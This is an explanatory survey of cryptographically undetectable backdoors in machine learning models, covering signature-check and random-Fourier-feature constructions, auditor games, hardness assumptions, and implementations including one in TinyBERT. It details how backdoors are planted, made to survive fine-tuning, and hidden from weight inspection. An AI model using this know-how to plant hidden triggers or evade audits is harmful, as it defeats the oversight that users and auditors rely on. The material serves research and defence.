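# Cryptographically undetectable backdoors in machine learning models, and what an auditor can still prove

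## What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever holds a secret change the model's output on inputs of their choosing, while the model behaves normally on everything else. Researchers have been planting backdoors in neural networks, and building tools to find them, since about 2017. In 2022 four cryptographers proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient inspection, even one that covers every number in the model, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as they appear to be. Later proofs extended the result to other kinds of model. Other research studies what a defender has to know or control to regain a guarantee.

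The problem arises because most people who use a model did not train it. Training takes computing power and expertise, so an organisation either commissions a model from an outside firm or downloads one from a public repository such as Hugging Face. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone can publish a model there without restriction. Whether commissioned or downloaded, the model arrives as a checkpoint, a file containing its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The recipient can run the model and read the weights, but did not watch the training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that only a few laboratories train the foundation models on which much else depends, so many users have to trust a few suppliers.

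### The bank and the loan classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which started this line of research, gives the standard example. A bank hires an outside firm, "Snoogle", to train a classifier that approves or denies loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and desired loan amount. Before using the classifier, the bank tests it on past applications that it kept back from training, and the accuracy is as good as Snoogle promised.

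But Snoogle has built in a backdoor that lets the company get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. Snoogle can now sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people the bank would have refused. The bank's accuracy test had almost no chance of catching this, because applications with exactly the right digits almost never appear in ordinary data.

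The trigger is the altered application, or the alteration itself. The backdoor key is the secret that lets Snoogle work out the right alteration for any customer. Formally, a backdoor is a pair of algorithms. The first, Backdoor, replaces honest training and returns a model h̃ and a key bk. The second, Activate, takes an input x and the key and returns a new input x′. The distance between x and x′ must stay below a fixed bound γ, and the model's output must flip, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x) when outputs are coded as +1 and −1.

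A backdoor doesn't need a key that works on all inputs. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) imagine a tax authority that buys a fraud detector from an outside company. As in the loan scheme, the company might sell tax evaders a key, here a particular way of writing their address ("133 E 64th St." for "133 East 64th Street") that gets their filings past the detector. Or it might build in a secret list of people whose filings always pass.

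Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that fool honestly trained classifiers. Some vulnerability to adversarial examples is almost unavoidable. *Backdoors in ML Models*, the MIT lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), gives the geometric reason. If inputs are random strings of n bits and a classifier errs on just 1% of them, almost every input is within roughly √n bit flips of an error, which is on the order of a hundred flips for 10,000 bits. A planted backdoor can work with far smaller changes, and it can be built so that only the key holder can exploit it.

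*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) describes a crude backdoor that is easy to build. The model checks whether the least significant bits of the input contain a password and, if they do, outputs whatever answer the neighbouring bits specify. Nobody will find a long password by testing the model, but anyone who reads its code will find the check and the password, and can then use the backdoor as well as its maker can. A good backdoor has to stay hidden from people who read the code. Ideally it is also non-replicable, meaning that people who have seen some doctored inputs still cannot make new ones.

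### The auditor's game

The 2022 work made "survives reading" precise with a guessing game from cryptography, played between a challenger and an auditor. Choudhary and colleagues use the following version.

1. The challenger fixes a collection of honest models, the clean reference distribution.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the auditor receives an honest model drawn from that collection. On tails, the auditor receives a backdoored one.
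3. The auditor examines the model and says which it is.

The auditor may know exactly how the attack works in general but doesn't know the attacker's random choices, including the trigger and the key. This follows a long-standing principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure even against someone who knows how it works.

The auditor's score is the advantage, |2 · Pr[correct] − 1|. It is 0 for an auditor who guesses blindly, and so is right half the time, and 1 for an auditor who is always right. It also equals the share of backdoored models that the auditor flags minus the share of clean models that the auditor flags. For example, an auditor who flags 56% of backdoored models and 44% of clean ones is right on 56% of each kind, so the advantage is 2 × 0.56 − 1 = 0.12, which matches 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12. Choudhary and colleagues measured an average advantage of 0.12 when they ran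 three published detectors against their own backdoor.

Subtracting the false alarms matters because a tool that catches 90% of backdoored models has an advantage of 0 if it also flags 90% of clean ones. An advantage of 0.12 is of little use in practice. In a repository where one model in a thousand has a backdoor, the auditor above flags about 440 models per thousand, and the chance that a flagged model is backdoored is about 0.13%, up from 0.1% before the audit.

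A backdoor counts as undetectable when every auditor of the permitted kind has a tiny advantage, but definitions differ on how tiny it must be. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues used the usual cryptographic standard, which requires the advantage to be negligible. This means it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², or one over any other fixed power of n, where n is a security parameter that grows with the size of the problem. Choudhary and colleagues require only that the advantage go to zero as the network gets wider, however slowly. The difference matters when one supplier ships many models. If a supplier backdoors 100 models independently, an auditor with an advantage of 0.12 might expect 56 flags, compared with 44 for clean models. The normal scatter is about 5, so the supplier starts to look suspicious. If the advantage on each model is negligible, the combined advantage is still negligible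 over any feasible number of models.

The choice of clean reference distribution matters at least as much. The 2022 definition uses the distribution of models that the honest training algorithm would return on the same data. Kalavasis and colleagues use honest models that have been scrambled, and Choudhary and colleagues use a clean published classifier with random noise added to some of its weights. The reference models in these two papers need not resemble anything honest training would produce, as long as they contain no backdoor. All three definitions are legitimate, but they support different conclusions. For example, a bank that refuses every scrambled model avoids the backdoors of Kalavasis and colleagues without detecting any of them, but it also refuses the honest scrambled models.

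### What the auditor can see, and how long the auditor can compute

An auditor with black-box access can submit inputs and look at outputs, and that is all. This is the position of a company that has no machine learning staff and simply tries the finished model on new data. An auditor with white-box access gets the complete description of the model, architecture and weights included. In the 2022 white-box results the auditor also gets the training data, and even the random numbers that the trainer claims to have used. (The bank's accuracy test is weaker than both. It yields one average score, and the 2022 work has a separate definition for auditors who see only averages.)

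Anyone with the weights can also run the model, so a white-box undetectable backdoor is also black-box undetectable. The reverse is not true, because the password backdoor can be found by inspecting the model even though testing won't reveal it. The 2022 paper showed how to add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any classifier, but proved white-box undetectability only for small and rather special networks. Much of the history in the coming sections is the attempt to get from the first property to the second.

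The other restriction is on the auditor's computing time. Most of the theorems concern efficient auditors, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Such an auditor may use randomness and methods that nobody has invented yet, but cannot try all 2ⁿ possible keys. Most backdoors need some such limit to be undetectable, since an auditor with unlimited time could often find the hidden structure by searching.

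A few backdoors are undetectable even to an auditor with unlimited computing power. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if the distribution of backdoored models is nearly the same as the distribution of clean ones, so that no amount of computing can reliably tell them apart. The total variation distance between the two distributions equals the largest advantage any auditor could achieve, whatever its resources. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that this distance is small for a certain class of deep networks.

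Nearly all of these definitions describe what happens as n grows, so they apply to families of ever larger models. An auditor cannot use a theorem based on them alone to calculate how many hours an audit of a particular checkpoint would take. That also requires an estimate of how hard the underlying mathematical problem is at that checkpoint's size, which most papers in this field do not provide.

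### Four different jobs

In the game, the auditor must judge the whole model without being given a suspicious input. The bank might care just as much about a different auditing task, and results about one task often provide little information about another.

An auditor might want to find a trigger, an input on which the hidden mechanism takes over. The backdoor is unelicitable if no efficient party without the key can do this. Detecting a backdoor doesn't always make it possible to find a trigger, and a backdoor can be undetectable even when outsiders can find triggers. Suppose the model checks for a digital signature (explained below) where the crude version checked for a password. Anyone who reads the code can see at once that something is wrong, but still cannot produce an input that passes the check. The opposite happens with one of the white-box constructions from 2022. No efficient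 auditor can tell that the model is backdoored, but according to Bogdanov and colleagues, an outsider without the key can efficiently find inputs that work better than the key holder's own. They measure "better" by how close together the model's outputs on two different inputs are.

The bank might instead want to know whether somebody has doctored a specific application. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) model this task as a game. The attacker picks an honest function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and then builds a second function that disagrees with the first on the trigger and on very few other inputs. The defender receives either the honest function with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which. Christiano and colleagues chose this task because the 2022 results had ruled out detecting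 a backdoor from the model alone. Seeing the input gives the defender more information, and for some classes of functions, called defendable, this is enough to recognise the trigger.

Finally, the bank may not need to know anything about the backdoor, so long as it does no harm. Mitigation means making a model's outputs safe without deciding whether the model is backdoored. Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, compares this to washing your hands without first checking them for germs. In 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that mitigation is possible for tasks where the correct answers follow a sufficiently simple pattern.

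A proof that nobody can detect a backdoor by inspecting the model does not rule out three other tasks, so the 2022 result does not show that defence is hopeless.

### The hard problems that the proofs rest on

Every proof that a backdoor withstands efficient auditors works the same way. It shows that an efficient auditor that did well in the game could be used to build an efficient program that solves a famous hard problem. If no such program exists, as is widely believed, then no such auditor exists either. "Undetectable" therefore always means "undetectable unless this problem turns out to be easy", and the same few problems recur across proofs.

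A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The usual candidate is multiplying two large primes. Computing the product is nearly instant, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes efficiently once they are large enough. Their existence is the weakest assumption in the field, and most of cryptography would be impossible without one-way functions.

They are also enough to build digital signatures. The owner of a secret signing key can attach a short string, the signature, to any message, and anybody with the matching public key can check it. Someone without the secret key cannot feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing many valid ones. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* dates the first scheme with a rigorous security proof to 1988. Shafi Goldwasser, who later led the 2022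 work, was one of its three inventors. To make a backdoor, an attacker can build the public-key check into a model, so that only the attacker can make inputs that pass it.

A lattice problem starts with a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The task is to find the shortest step from one grid point to another, or at least estimate its length. This can be done by eye in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions no efficient method is known in general, even for quantum computers. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers is therefore based on lattice problems. A related problem is to distinguish ordinary random noise from noise with faint stripes along a single hidden direction. This problem is useful to an attacker because the initial weights of a neural network are normally random noise.

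The planted clique problem is to decide whether someone has secretly picked k points in a random graph and joined all of them to one another. The random graph has n points, and a coin flip determines whether each pair is joined. With 10,000 points, chance alone produces fully joined groups of around 20, so an exhaustive search would find and recognise a planted group of 60. But researchers believe that no efficient method works when k is well below √n, which here is 100. If they are right, sparse PCA detection is hard too. This is the problem of deciding whether random data have some extra variance along an unknown direction with few non-zero entries, and two of the white-box constructions rely on its being hard.

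Obfuscation means rewriting a program to make its code unintelligible while it still does the same thing at roughly the same speed. The proofs use a more precisely defined form, indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires that if two programs of equal size behave identically, their obfuscated versions cannot be told apart by their code. Cryptographers have constructions they believe are secure, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe them as far from practical.

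Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. A proof that one-way functions exist would also settle the P versus NP question, which is still open. Cryptographers believe the problems are hard because decades of attacks have failed, but new attacks can change such beliefs. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the American post-quantum standards. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported a new quantum attack on certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the company found no improved attack, quantum or classical, on mainstream systems that use lattices without that structure.

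### Before 2022

Early research on backdoors in neural networks used none of this apparatus. Early attackers used data poisoning, which means adding doctored examples to the training set. In BadNets, an attack from 2017, the trigger was a fixed visible patch on an image, and the network learned to associate the patch with a class the attacker chose.

Defenders then looked for traces of these attacks. For each output class, a detector called Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that pushes inputs into that class, and it raises an alarm if one class needs an unusually small change. This works well against patches, so attackers moved on to triggers that warp the whole image very slightly and leave no small patch to find. Other defenders searched a network's internal representations for statistical traces of poisoned data. Some attackers then stopped poisoning data and edited the weights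 by hand.

Goldwasser and colleagues called the contest between backdoor attacks and detectors a game of cat and mouse, and it had no obvious end. The next detector might catch an attack that had beaten all the published ones, and catching every published attack gave no assurance against unpublished ones. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, Goldwasser's coauthor on the 2022 paper, told Quanta Magazine that the field's methods reminded him "of the 1950s and 1960s in cryptography", when people built systems that seemed to work but had no theory for judging whether they did.

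The closest forerunner of the 2022 work by Goldwasser and colleagues is a 2021 paper by Sanghyun Hong, Nicholas Carlini and Alexey Kurakin, who planted backdoors by altering weights directly. They asserted that the changes "do not introduce artifacts", and their evidence was that existing defences did not detect the backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues thought it plausible that some of these handcrafted backdoors were undetectable in the strict sense, but this could not be proved without a definition of undetectability.

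## 2022: The first proofs, from digital signatures and from random weights

In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues planted backdoors in two ways. The first adds a digital signature check to a finished classifier. The second follows the honest training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. This second method hides the backdoor even from someone who reads the weights.

### A signature check beside the classifier

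The idea is easiest to follow in a weaker version without cryptography. The attacker divides the input's coordinates into n groups and picks a secret string of n random bits. A small circuit added to the network computes whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative coordinates, then checks whether the n results match the secret string. Any particular input passes this check with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so testing won't find one. The attacker can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one coordinate per group. When an input passes, the circuit replaces the classifier's output with a value the attacker has written into one further coordinate.

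Like the password backdoor, this one is open to anyone who reads the network. A digital signature removes that fault. The attacker generates a secret signing key sk and a public verification key vk, and puts only vk into the model. The model then treats each input as three parts, x = (w, y, σ), where w is the main content, y is a single bit, and σ is a stretch of n bits, long enough to hold a signature. If h is the original classifier, the backdoored one is

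h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y) under vk,

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To activate the backdoor, the attacker sets y to 0 to get an output of +1 or to 1 to get −1, signs (w, y) with sk, and replaces σ with the signature. This changes at most n + 1 bits. If the inputs are real numbers, the sign of each number can encode one bit. Networks of simple threshold units can compute any Boolean circuit, so the verifier can be part of the network itself. With a suitable signature scheme, the verifier needs only a constant number of layers.

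The trigger is small only relative to a long input. Ed25519, a common signature scheme, produces 512-bit signatures. An image has plenty of room for that, but a loan application with five fields has little. Even in an input of 10,000 bits, about half of the 512 bits would have to change, which is more than the hundred or so flips that usually produce an ordinary adversarial example. For very long inputs, the lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan and colleagues give a trigger size of n^ε for any ε > 0, or even a power of log n, where n is now the length of the input.

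### What outsiders cannot do

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor of this kind that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. The backdoor is also unelicitable, meaning that even an auditor with complete copies of both models, h̃ and h, could not produce an input on which they disagree. This property is the simplest to prove. The models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so finding such an input without sk means forging a signature, which is infeasible by assumption. Reading the weights doesn't help, because they reveal only vk.

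The backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable. An auditor who can only submit inputs has only a negligible chance of submitting one with a valid signature, and on all other inputs the backdoored model gives the same answer as the original classifier. For the same reason, the backdoored model is as accurate as the original on any test the bank can run.

Non-replicability concerns whether people who have seen triggers can use them to make new ones. If some of Snoogle's customers pool their doctored loan applications, for example, they can resubmit them but should not be able to use them to make one for a neighbour. Because the classifier may have ordinary adversarial examples, which anyone might find, the definition compares two people who both have the model, one of whom can also request triggers for inputs of their choice. The backdoor is non-replicable if this access adds only a negligible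 amount to the chance of finding a new adversarial example.

The proof works by swapping keys. A new adversarial example found with the help of triggers cannot contain a fresh valid signature, since that would be a forgery, so it must exploit some ordinary weakness of h. Someone without any triggers could generate a new pair of keys, put the new vk into the model, make as many triggers as they like with the new sk, and run the same search. Any ordinary weakness this search finds is also present in the real model, so the original triggers were unnecessary.

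The attacker needs to sign the bit that sets the output along with the content. Otherwise, as van Harskamp (2025) points out in *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, an observer could take one trigger, change that bit, and have a new trigger with the opposite output.

An auditor with the weights will still find the verifier, a block of the network that checks signatures against a fixed key and can override the output. Goldwasser and colleagues tried to make this block look more natural by using a lattice-based signature, which is verified mostly with linear equations modulo a fixed number. Sine units handle the modular arithmetic well, and the whole check fits into four layers. The researchers could not prove that this version is undetectable to someone reading the weights.

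An auditor who finds the signature check can also disable it. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues suggest overwriting the coordinates that hold the signature with zeros or random values before the model receives the input. The auditor must know where the signature goes, and a bank with only black-box access doesn't know this. A defence called smoothing, which adds random noise to the whole input and averages the outputs, doesn't require knowing the location, but error-correcting codes can help a signature survive a limited amount of noise.

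### Surviving further training

A client might try to destroy a backdoor by training the model a little more. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in that weight alone would affect the loss, the measure of the model's error. If tiny changes to a weight have no effect on the loss, the weight doesn't change. This is true of most of the verifier's weights, because the check fails on every input the client can produce and, if its last unit is a threshold unit, small changes to the earlier weights leave the output at exactly 0.

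Goldwasser and colleagues proved more generally that anyone can rewrite any neural network N as a network N′ that computes the same function and that gradient descent will never change, whatever the loss function and however many steps the client runs. N′ consists of three copies of N and a final unit that takes a majority vote, so it is one layer deeper than N and larger by only a constant factor. Changing one weight in one copy can alter only that copy's output, and the other two outvote it. Small changes to the final unit don't affect the result either, because the three copies always agree and their outputs sum to 0 or 3, far from the threshold of 3/2. Every partial derivative is therefore zero.

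The theorem shows that no amount of ordinary fine-tuning is guaranteed to remove a backdoor, but it has practical limits. The proof uses copies that output exactly 0 or 1, as threshold units do, whereas networks trained in practice have smooth outputs. A client who fine-tunes N′ will also notice that the weights don't change, which is strange enough to raise suspicion. Finally, the proof covers only gradient descent. Adding noise to all the weights, for example, changes several copies at once and can break the vote.

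### Signature backdoors in working models

The 2022 paper contained no experiments, but others have since built the signature construction. Van Harskamp attached an RSA signature check to TinyBERT, a small language model used here to score how similar two sentences are. The check did not measurably slow the model down, but the trigger is a signature of 256 characters at the end of the text, which a person reading the input could hardly miss. Van Harskamp then rebuilt the hashing and verification out of neural network operations, to make the check harder to notice for someone reading the model. That raised the running time from about 0.5 to 3.2 seconds, mostly because of the hashing.

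Images hide a signature much better. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) wrote the message and signature into the least significant bits of pixels, where people cannot see them. They tested ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. On photographs from ImageNet, its accuracy was 80.11% with or without the backdoor, and fell to 1.03% when the images carried valid signatures. On CIFAR-10, which has much smaller photographs, it fell from about 92% to 0.8%. A signature placed even one pixel off did not activate the backdoor, so resizing or recompressing an image would probably disable the trigger too.

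In these backdoors, extracting a long post-quantum signature from an ImageNet picture took up to 25.8 times as long as running the classifier. The black-box definition covers only the model's answers, so an auditor who also measures response times has information the theorem does not account for. Ngo and colleagues expect faster decoding to reduce the delay. They also use the same mechanism for legitimate purposes, such as a watermark that lets a model's owner prove ownership by producing valid signatures. They note that other researchers have since built cryptographic backdoors into language models.

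### Hiding a key in random Fourier features

To get past an auditor who reads the weights, the attacker cannot add anything that honest training would not have produced. Goldwasser and colleagues found an opening in random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The method builds a network with one hidden layer, whose weights it draws at random and never trains. The classifier is

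h(x) = sgn( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + uᵢ)) ),

where sgn takes the sign of the total and i runs over the m hidden units. Each gᵢ is a list of d independent draws from the standard normal (Gaussian) distribution, one for each coordinate of the input. The inner product ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, and uᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training chooses only the output weights wᵢ.

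The attacker follows this recipe exactly, except when drawing the gᵢ. They come from a distribution that looks Gaussian but depends on the backdoor key bk, which is now a vector with as many coordinates as the input. For every hidden unit, ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is very close to a whole number plus one half. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds the key to the input, so x′ = x + bk. Inside each cosine this gives

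2π(⟨gᵢ, x + bk⟩ + uᵢ) ≈ 2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + uᵢ) + 2π(j + ½)

for some whole number j. The j full turns make no difference to a cosine, and the remaining half turn reverses its sign. For example, if ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + uᵢ is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. Adding 3.5 gives 3.6, and the cosine becomes −0.81. Since the same thing happens in all m units, the whole sum changes sign, and so does the classification.

The argument works however the client wants the output weights trained, even if the client insists on a method designed to resist adversarial examples. But the proof requires the sum to be some distance from zero for every input. If each ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is within δ of a half-integer, the errors can add up to on the order of √m · δ, and the sum must be farther from zero than that for its sign to flip reliably.

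A variant in the lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan and colleagues makes each ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ close to a whole number instead. Adding the key then leaves every cosine unchanged, so the attacker can move an input a long way and still get the same output.

### Why the weights look random

The security of this backdoor rests on a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE), which Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang introduced in 2021. A solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. In one case, z is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to y. In the other case,

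z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1),

where s is a secret vector of length 1, e is a small Gaussian error with standard deviation β, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The solver has to say which case it is. Bruna and colleagues proved that when γ is at least 2√d and β is not too small, an efficient solver would give an efficient quantum algorithm for estimating the lengths of short vectors in arbitrary lattices. According to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026), a later proof starts from the ordinary learning-with-errors problem and does not need the quantum step.

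To get weights for the backdoor, the attacker keeps only the vectors y whose z is close to ½. With bk = γs, the inner product ⟨y, bk⟩ = γ⟨y, s⟩ is then close to a half-integer, as the backdoor requires. Along the direction s, these vectors lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, so cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". In every other direction they look like ordinary Gaussian noise.

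The layers are hard to find because they are so close together. With a key on ten coordinates, γ is 2√10, or about 6.3, and the layers are about 0.16 standard deviations apart. Along a direction just five degrees away from s, the layers blur into a smooth bell curve. Several backdoor detectors search for directions with unusual variance, but they find nothing here because the variance along s is almost exactly 1, as it is in every other direction.

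The proof turns a successful auditor into a program that tells pancakes from Gaussian noise.

1. The program receives m vectors, which are either plain Gaussian noise or pancakes with an unknown key.
2. It uses them as the hidden weights of a network, draws the numbers uᵢ, and trains the output weights honestly on the client's data.
3. It hands the network to the auditor and repeats the auditor's verdict.

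The program has carried out exactly the honest training if the vectors were plain noise, and exactly the attack if they were pancakes. It therefore tells pancakes from noise with the same advantage that the auditor has in telling backdoored models from honest ones, and this advantage is negligible if the lattice problems are hard. Giving the auditor the training data and the random numbers doesn't help, because the random numbers are those same vectors, which nobody can tell from noise.

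### How small the trigger is, and what the proof then covers

The key described so far alters every coordinate of the input. To make it smaller, Goldwasser and colleagues put the pancakes on d^(1/c) secretly chosen coordinates, for any whole number c, and fill the remaining weights with ordinary Gaussian noise. The key then changes only those d^(1/c) coordinates and has length 2d^(1/2c). For d = 10,000 and c = 4, it changes 10 coordinates and has a length of about 6.3. An ordinary adversarial example would typically need changes on the order of √d, or 100.

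But the smaller trigger makes the proof weaker. The lattice problem behind it now has as many dimensions as the key has coordinates, and in 10 dimensions it is easy. An auditor would still have to find which 10 of the 10,000 coordinates matter. That may be difficult, but the proof doesn't establish how difficult. With a key on 500 coordinates, the lattice problem would be large enough that nobody knows an efficient way to solve it. The key's length would be about 45, still less than 100, but it would alter 5% of the input. Whatever the key's length, the changes to individual coordinates average about 2 in size (as a root mean square), which would be far outside the permitted range for pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

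The key is also easy to steal. Anyone who sees an application before and after "profile-cleaning" can subtract one from the other to get bk, then use it to flip the decision on any other application. Collins and colleagues point out that even without such a pair, a client who keeps logs might notice the same offset in many unrelated inputs. The theorem covers inspection of the model, not this kind of evidence.

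The construction is also limited to networks that few people would use today, with one hidden layer whose weights stay random. In ordinary deep learning, training changes the initial random weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive it. They showed that checking the training computation is not enough if the trainer chooses the random numbers. A client could address this by supplying the randomness and demanding a proof of honest training, as Alam and Saalmann (2026) describe in *Backdoors in ML*, notes from a lecture in the same MIT course.

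### What happened when people built it

Two groups have implemented the Fourier-feature backdoor, and both found it fairly easy. Van Harskamp trained a network to decide whether points in a plane lie inside a circle. The honest network was right 99.4% of the time and the backdoored one 99.3%. Adding the key reduced the backdoored network's accuracy to 6.6%.

Collins and colleagues used inputs with 64 coordinates, a key on 10 of them, and 1,200 hidden units. They needed only standard Python numerical libraries. At first the key flipped 87% of predictions, well short of the near-certainty in the theorem, because the error term √m · δ was far too large. Their program had set δ to 0.1, which made the term about 3.5. With δ = 0.001 the term fell to 0.035, and the key flipped 99.8% to 99.9% of predictions.

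They also ran six statistical tests on the weights and outputs, and none found a significant difference between the backdoored and clean networks. This is weak evidence of undetectability, because none of the tests looks for closely spaced layers along an unknown direction, as a serious attack on the scheme would. Collins and colleagues never used more than 128 input coordinates or a key on more than 40, and they do not claim that detection is hard at these sizes. Their results show that the mechanism works and that building it takes no special expertise.

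The control experiments show that anyone can flip a prediction in these networks in about two attempts by adding random vectors about as large as the secret key. When Collins and colleagues added a random key instead of the real one, it flipped about 49% of predictions. When van Harskamp added random noise to the inputs, accuracy fell to 50%. Both took this as a sign that the real key is special, and it is more reliable. But random vectors also work because a random shift of length 6.3 typically moves the inside of each cosine by several full turns, which scrambles the sum. The secret key therefore only raises the chance of a flip from about 50% to near-certainty, a much smaller gain than the signing key provides. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa later made a similar criticism in general form.

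### Random ReLU networks and sparse PCA

An appendix to the 2022 paper applies the same method to a different network, to show that it does not depend on cosines. The hidden units are now ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The classifier averages them and compares the result with a threshold t:

h(x) = sgn( −t + (1/m) Σᵢ ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩) ).

The gᵢ are again random Gaussian vectors that stay untrained, and training sets only t.

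This backdoor relies on sparse PCA detection, the task of deciding whether m vectors come from the normal distribution N(0, I) or from N(0, I + θννᵀ). The first has variance 1 in every direction, and the second differs only in having variance 1 + θ along a secret direction ν, a vector of length 1 with only k non-zero coordinates. The attacker draws the hidden weight vectors gᵢ from the second distribution and keeps ν as the key. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of the key to the input x, giving x′ = x + λν. This spreads the values ⟨gᵢ, x′⟩ more widely. Since a ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, the average of its outputs rises and crosses the threshold. The backdoor could turn refusals into approvals but not the reverse.

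Goldwasser and colleagues only sketch a proof, and they allow parameters that make the backdoor detectable. They let θ be a constant while k is much smaller than √d. With d = m = 10,000, k = 10 and θ = 1, an auditor can find the key coordinates by computing the variance of the weights attached to each input coordinate. This variance will be about 1 for ordinary coordinates, with a standard deviation of about 0.014, and around 1.1 for the ten key coordinates, some seven standard deviations higher. Reducing θ to 0.1 lowers the excess to 0.01, which is too small to distinguish from random variation.

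Even then, the auditor's advantage is not negligible. An auditor can add up the squares of all 100 million hidden weights and guess "backdoored" if the total is high. At θ = 0.1 this crude test has an advantage of about 0.03, which shrinks only in proportion to θ. The construction can therefore guarantee at most that the auditor's advantage tends to zero as the network grows, written o(1). This is a weaker guarantee than the negligible advantage in the Fourier-feature theorem.

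When θ is small, the attacker also gains almost nothing from knowing the key. With honest weights, the average of the ReLUs is close to the length of the input divided by √(2π), which is 0.40 for an input of length 1. The appendix requires λ to be greater than 1/θ, so at θ = 0.1 the attacker adds a vector of length at least 10. Adding a vector of length 10 along the secret direction raises the average to about 4.2, while adding one in almost any other direction raises it to about 4.0. Both averages are far above any threshold that could usefully separate inputs of length 1, so either vector would push the input past the threshold.

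Van Harskamp's implementation could not show that the backdoor works. On the circle task, the honest ReLU network was right only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The key reduced the backdoored network's accuracy from 53% to 45%, while random noise reduced it to 43%. The appendix is best read as a sign that the approach might extend to other networks and other hard problems.

### Certificates of robustness

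The 2022 results also affect people who are not worried about dishonest suppliers. Much research on adversarial examples aims to certify that a classifier is robust, meaning that no small change to an input will alter its output. Suppose a training method always produces perfectly robust classifiers. If this method has an undetectable backdoor, an attacker can produce classifiers that look the same as the robust ones to every efficient test, even though every input has an adversarial example. Any efficient test that always rejects the backdoored classifiers will therefore reject nearly all the robust ones too.

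The scope of this argument depends on what the tester can examine. If the tester can only query the classifier, the signature construction applies to every training method, as long as the trigger is smaller than the changes the certificate is supposed to cover. If the tester can read the weights, the argument requires a white-box undetectable backdoor for that particular training method, and in 2022 the only fully worked-out example was for random Fourier features. The argument also assumes that the tester receives a finished classifier and has to judge it as it stands. Smoothing avoids the problem by replacing the classifier with an averaged version whose robustness follows from the averaging.

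Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether one backdoor could combine the strengths of their two methods, so that reading the weights would not reveal it and seeing triggers would not let anyone else use it. They doubted that the natural approach, obfuscating the signature check, would be enough, because the guarantee of indistinguishability obfuscation seemed too weak to ensure that the result would look like an honestly trained model.

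## 2024: Obfuscation extends the result to deep networks and language models

In 2024 Kalavasis and colleagues built a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and prevents people who have seen triggers from making new ones. The 2022 methods had offered these two properties only separately. The new method works on networks of any depth, however the supplier trains them, but it assumes that honest suppliers obfuscate their networks before releasing them.

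### What indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees

Cryptographers first hoped for something stronger, called virtual black-box obfuscation. Under that definition, people can learn nothing from the obfuscated code that they couldn't learn by running the program. An auditor with the weights would learn no more than one who can only submit inputs, and obfuscating the 2022 signature backdoor would hide it completely. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can do this for all programs. They constructed programs with a secret that people can extract if they have the code, in any form, but not if they can only submit inputs.

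The same paper proposed indistinguishability obfuscation, usually written iO, as a weaker goal. An obfuscator takes a circuit, which is a program written as logic gates, and returns another circuit. It has to run in polynomial time and meet two conditions:

1. iO(C) gives the same output as C on every input.
2. If C₀ and C₁ have the same size and agree on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell iO(C₀) from iO(C₁) with more than negligible advantage.

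The second condition applies only to circuits that agree on every input, and it does not require the obfuscated circuit to hide the secrets it contains. Someone with unlimited computing time could satisfy both conditions by replacing each circuit with the alphabetically first circuit of the same size that computes the same function. If the original is a simple password check, the replacement might well be a circuit in which anyone can read the password.

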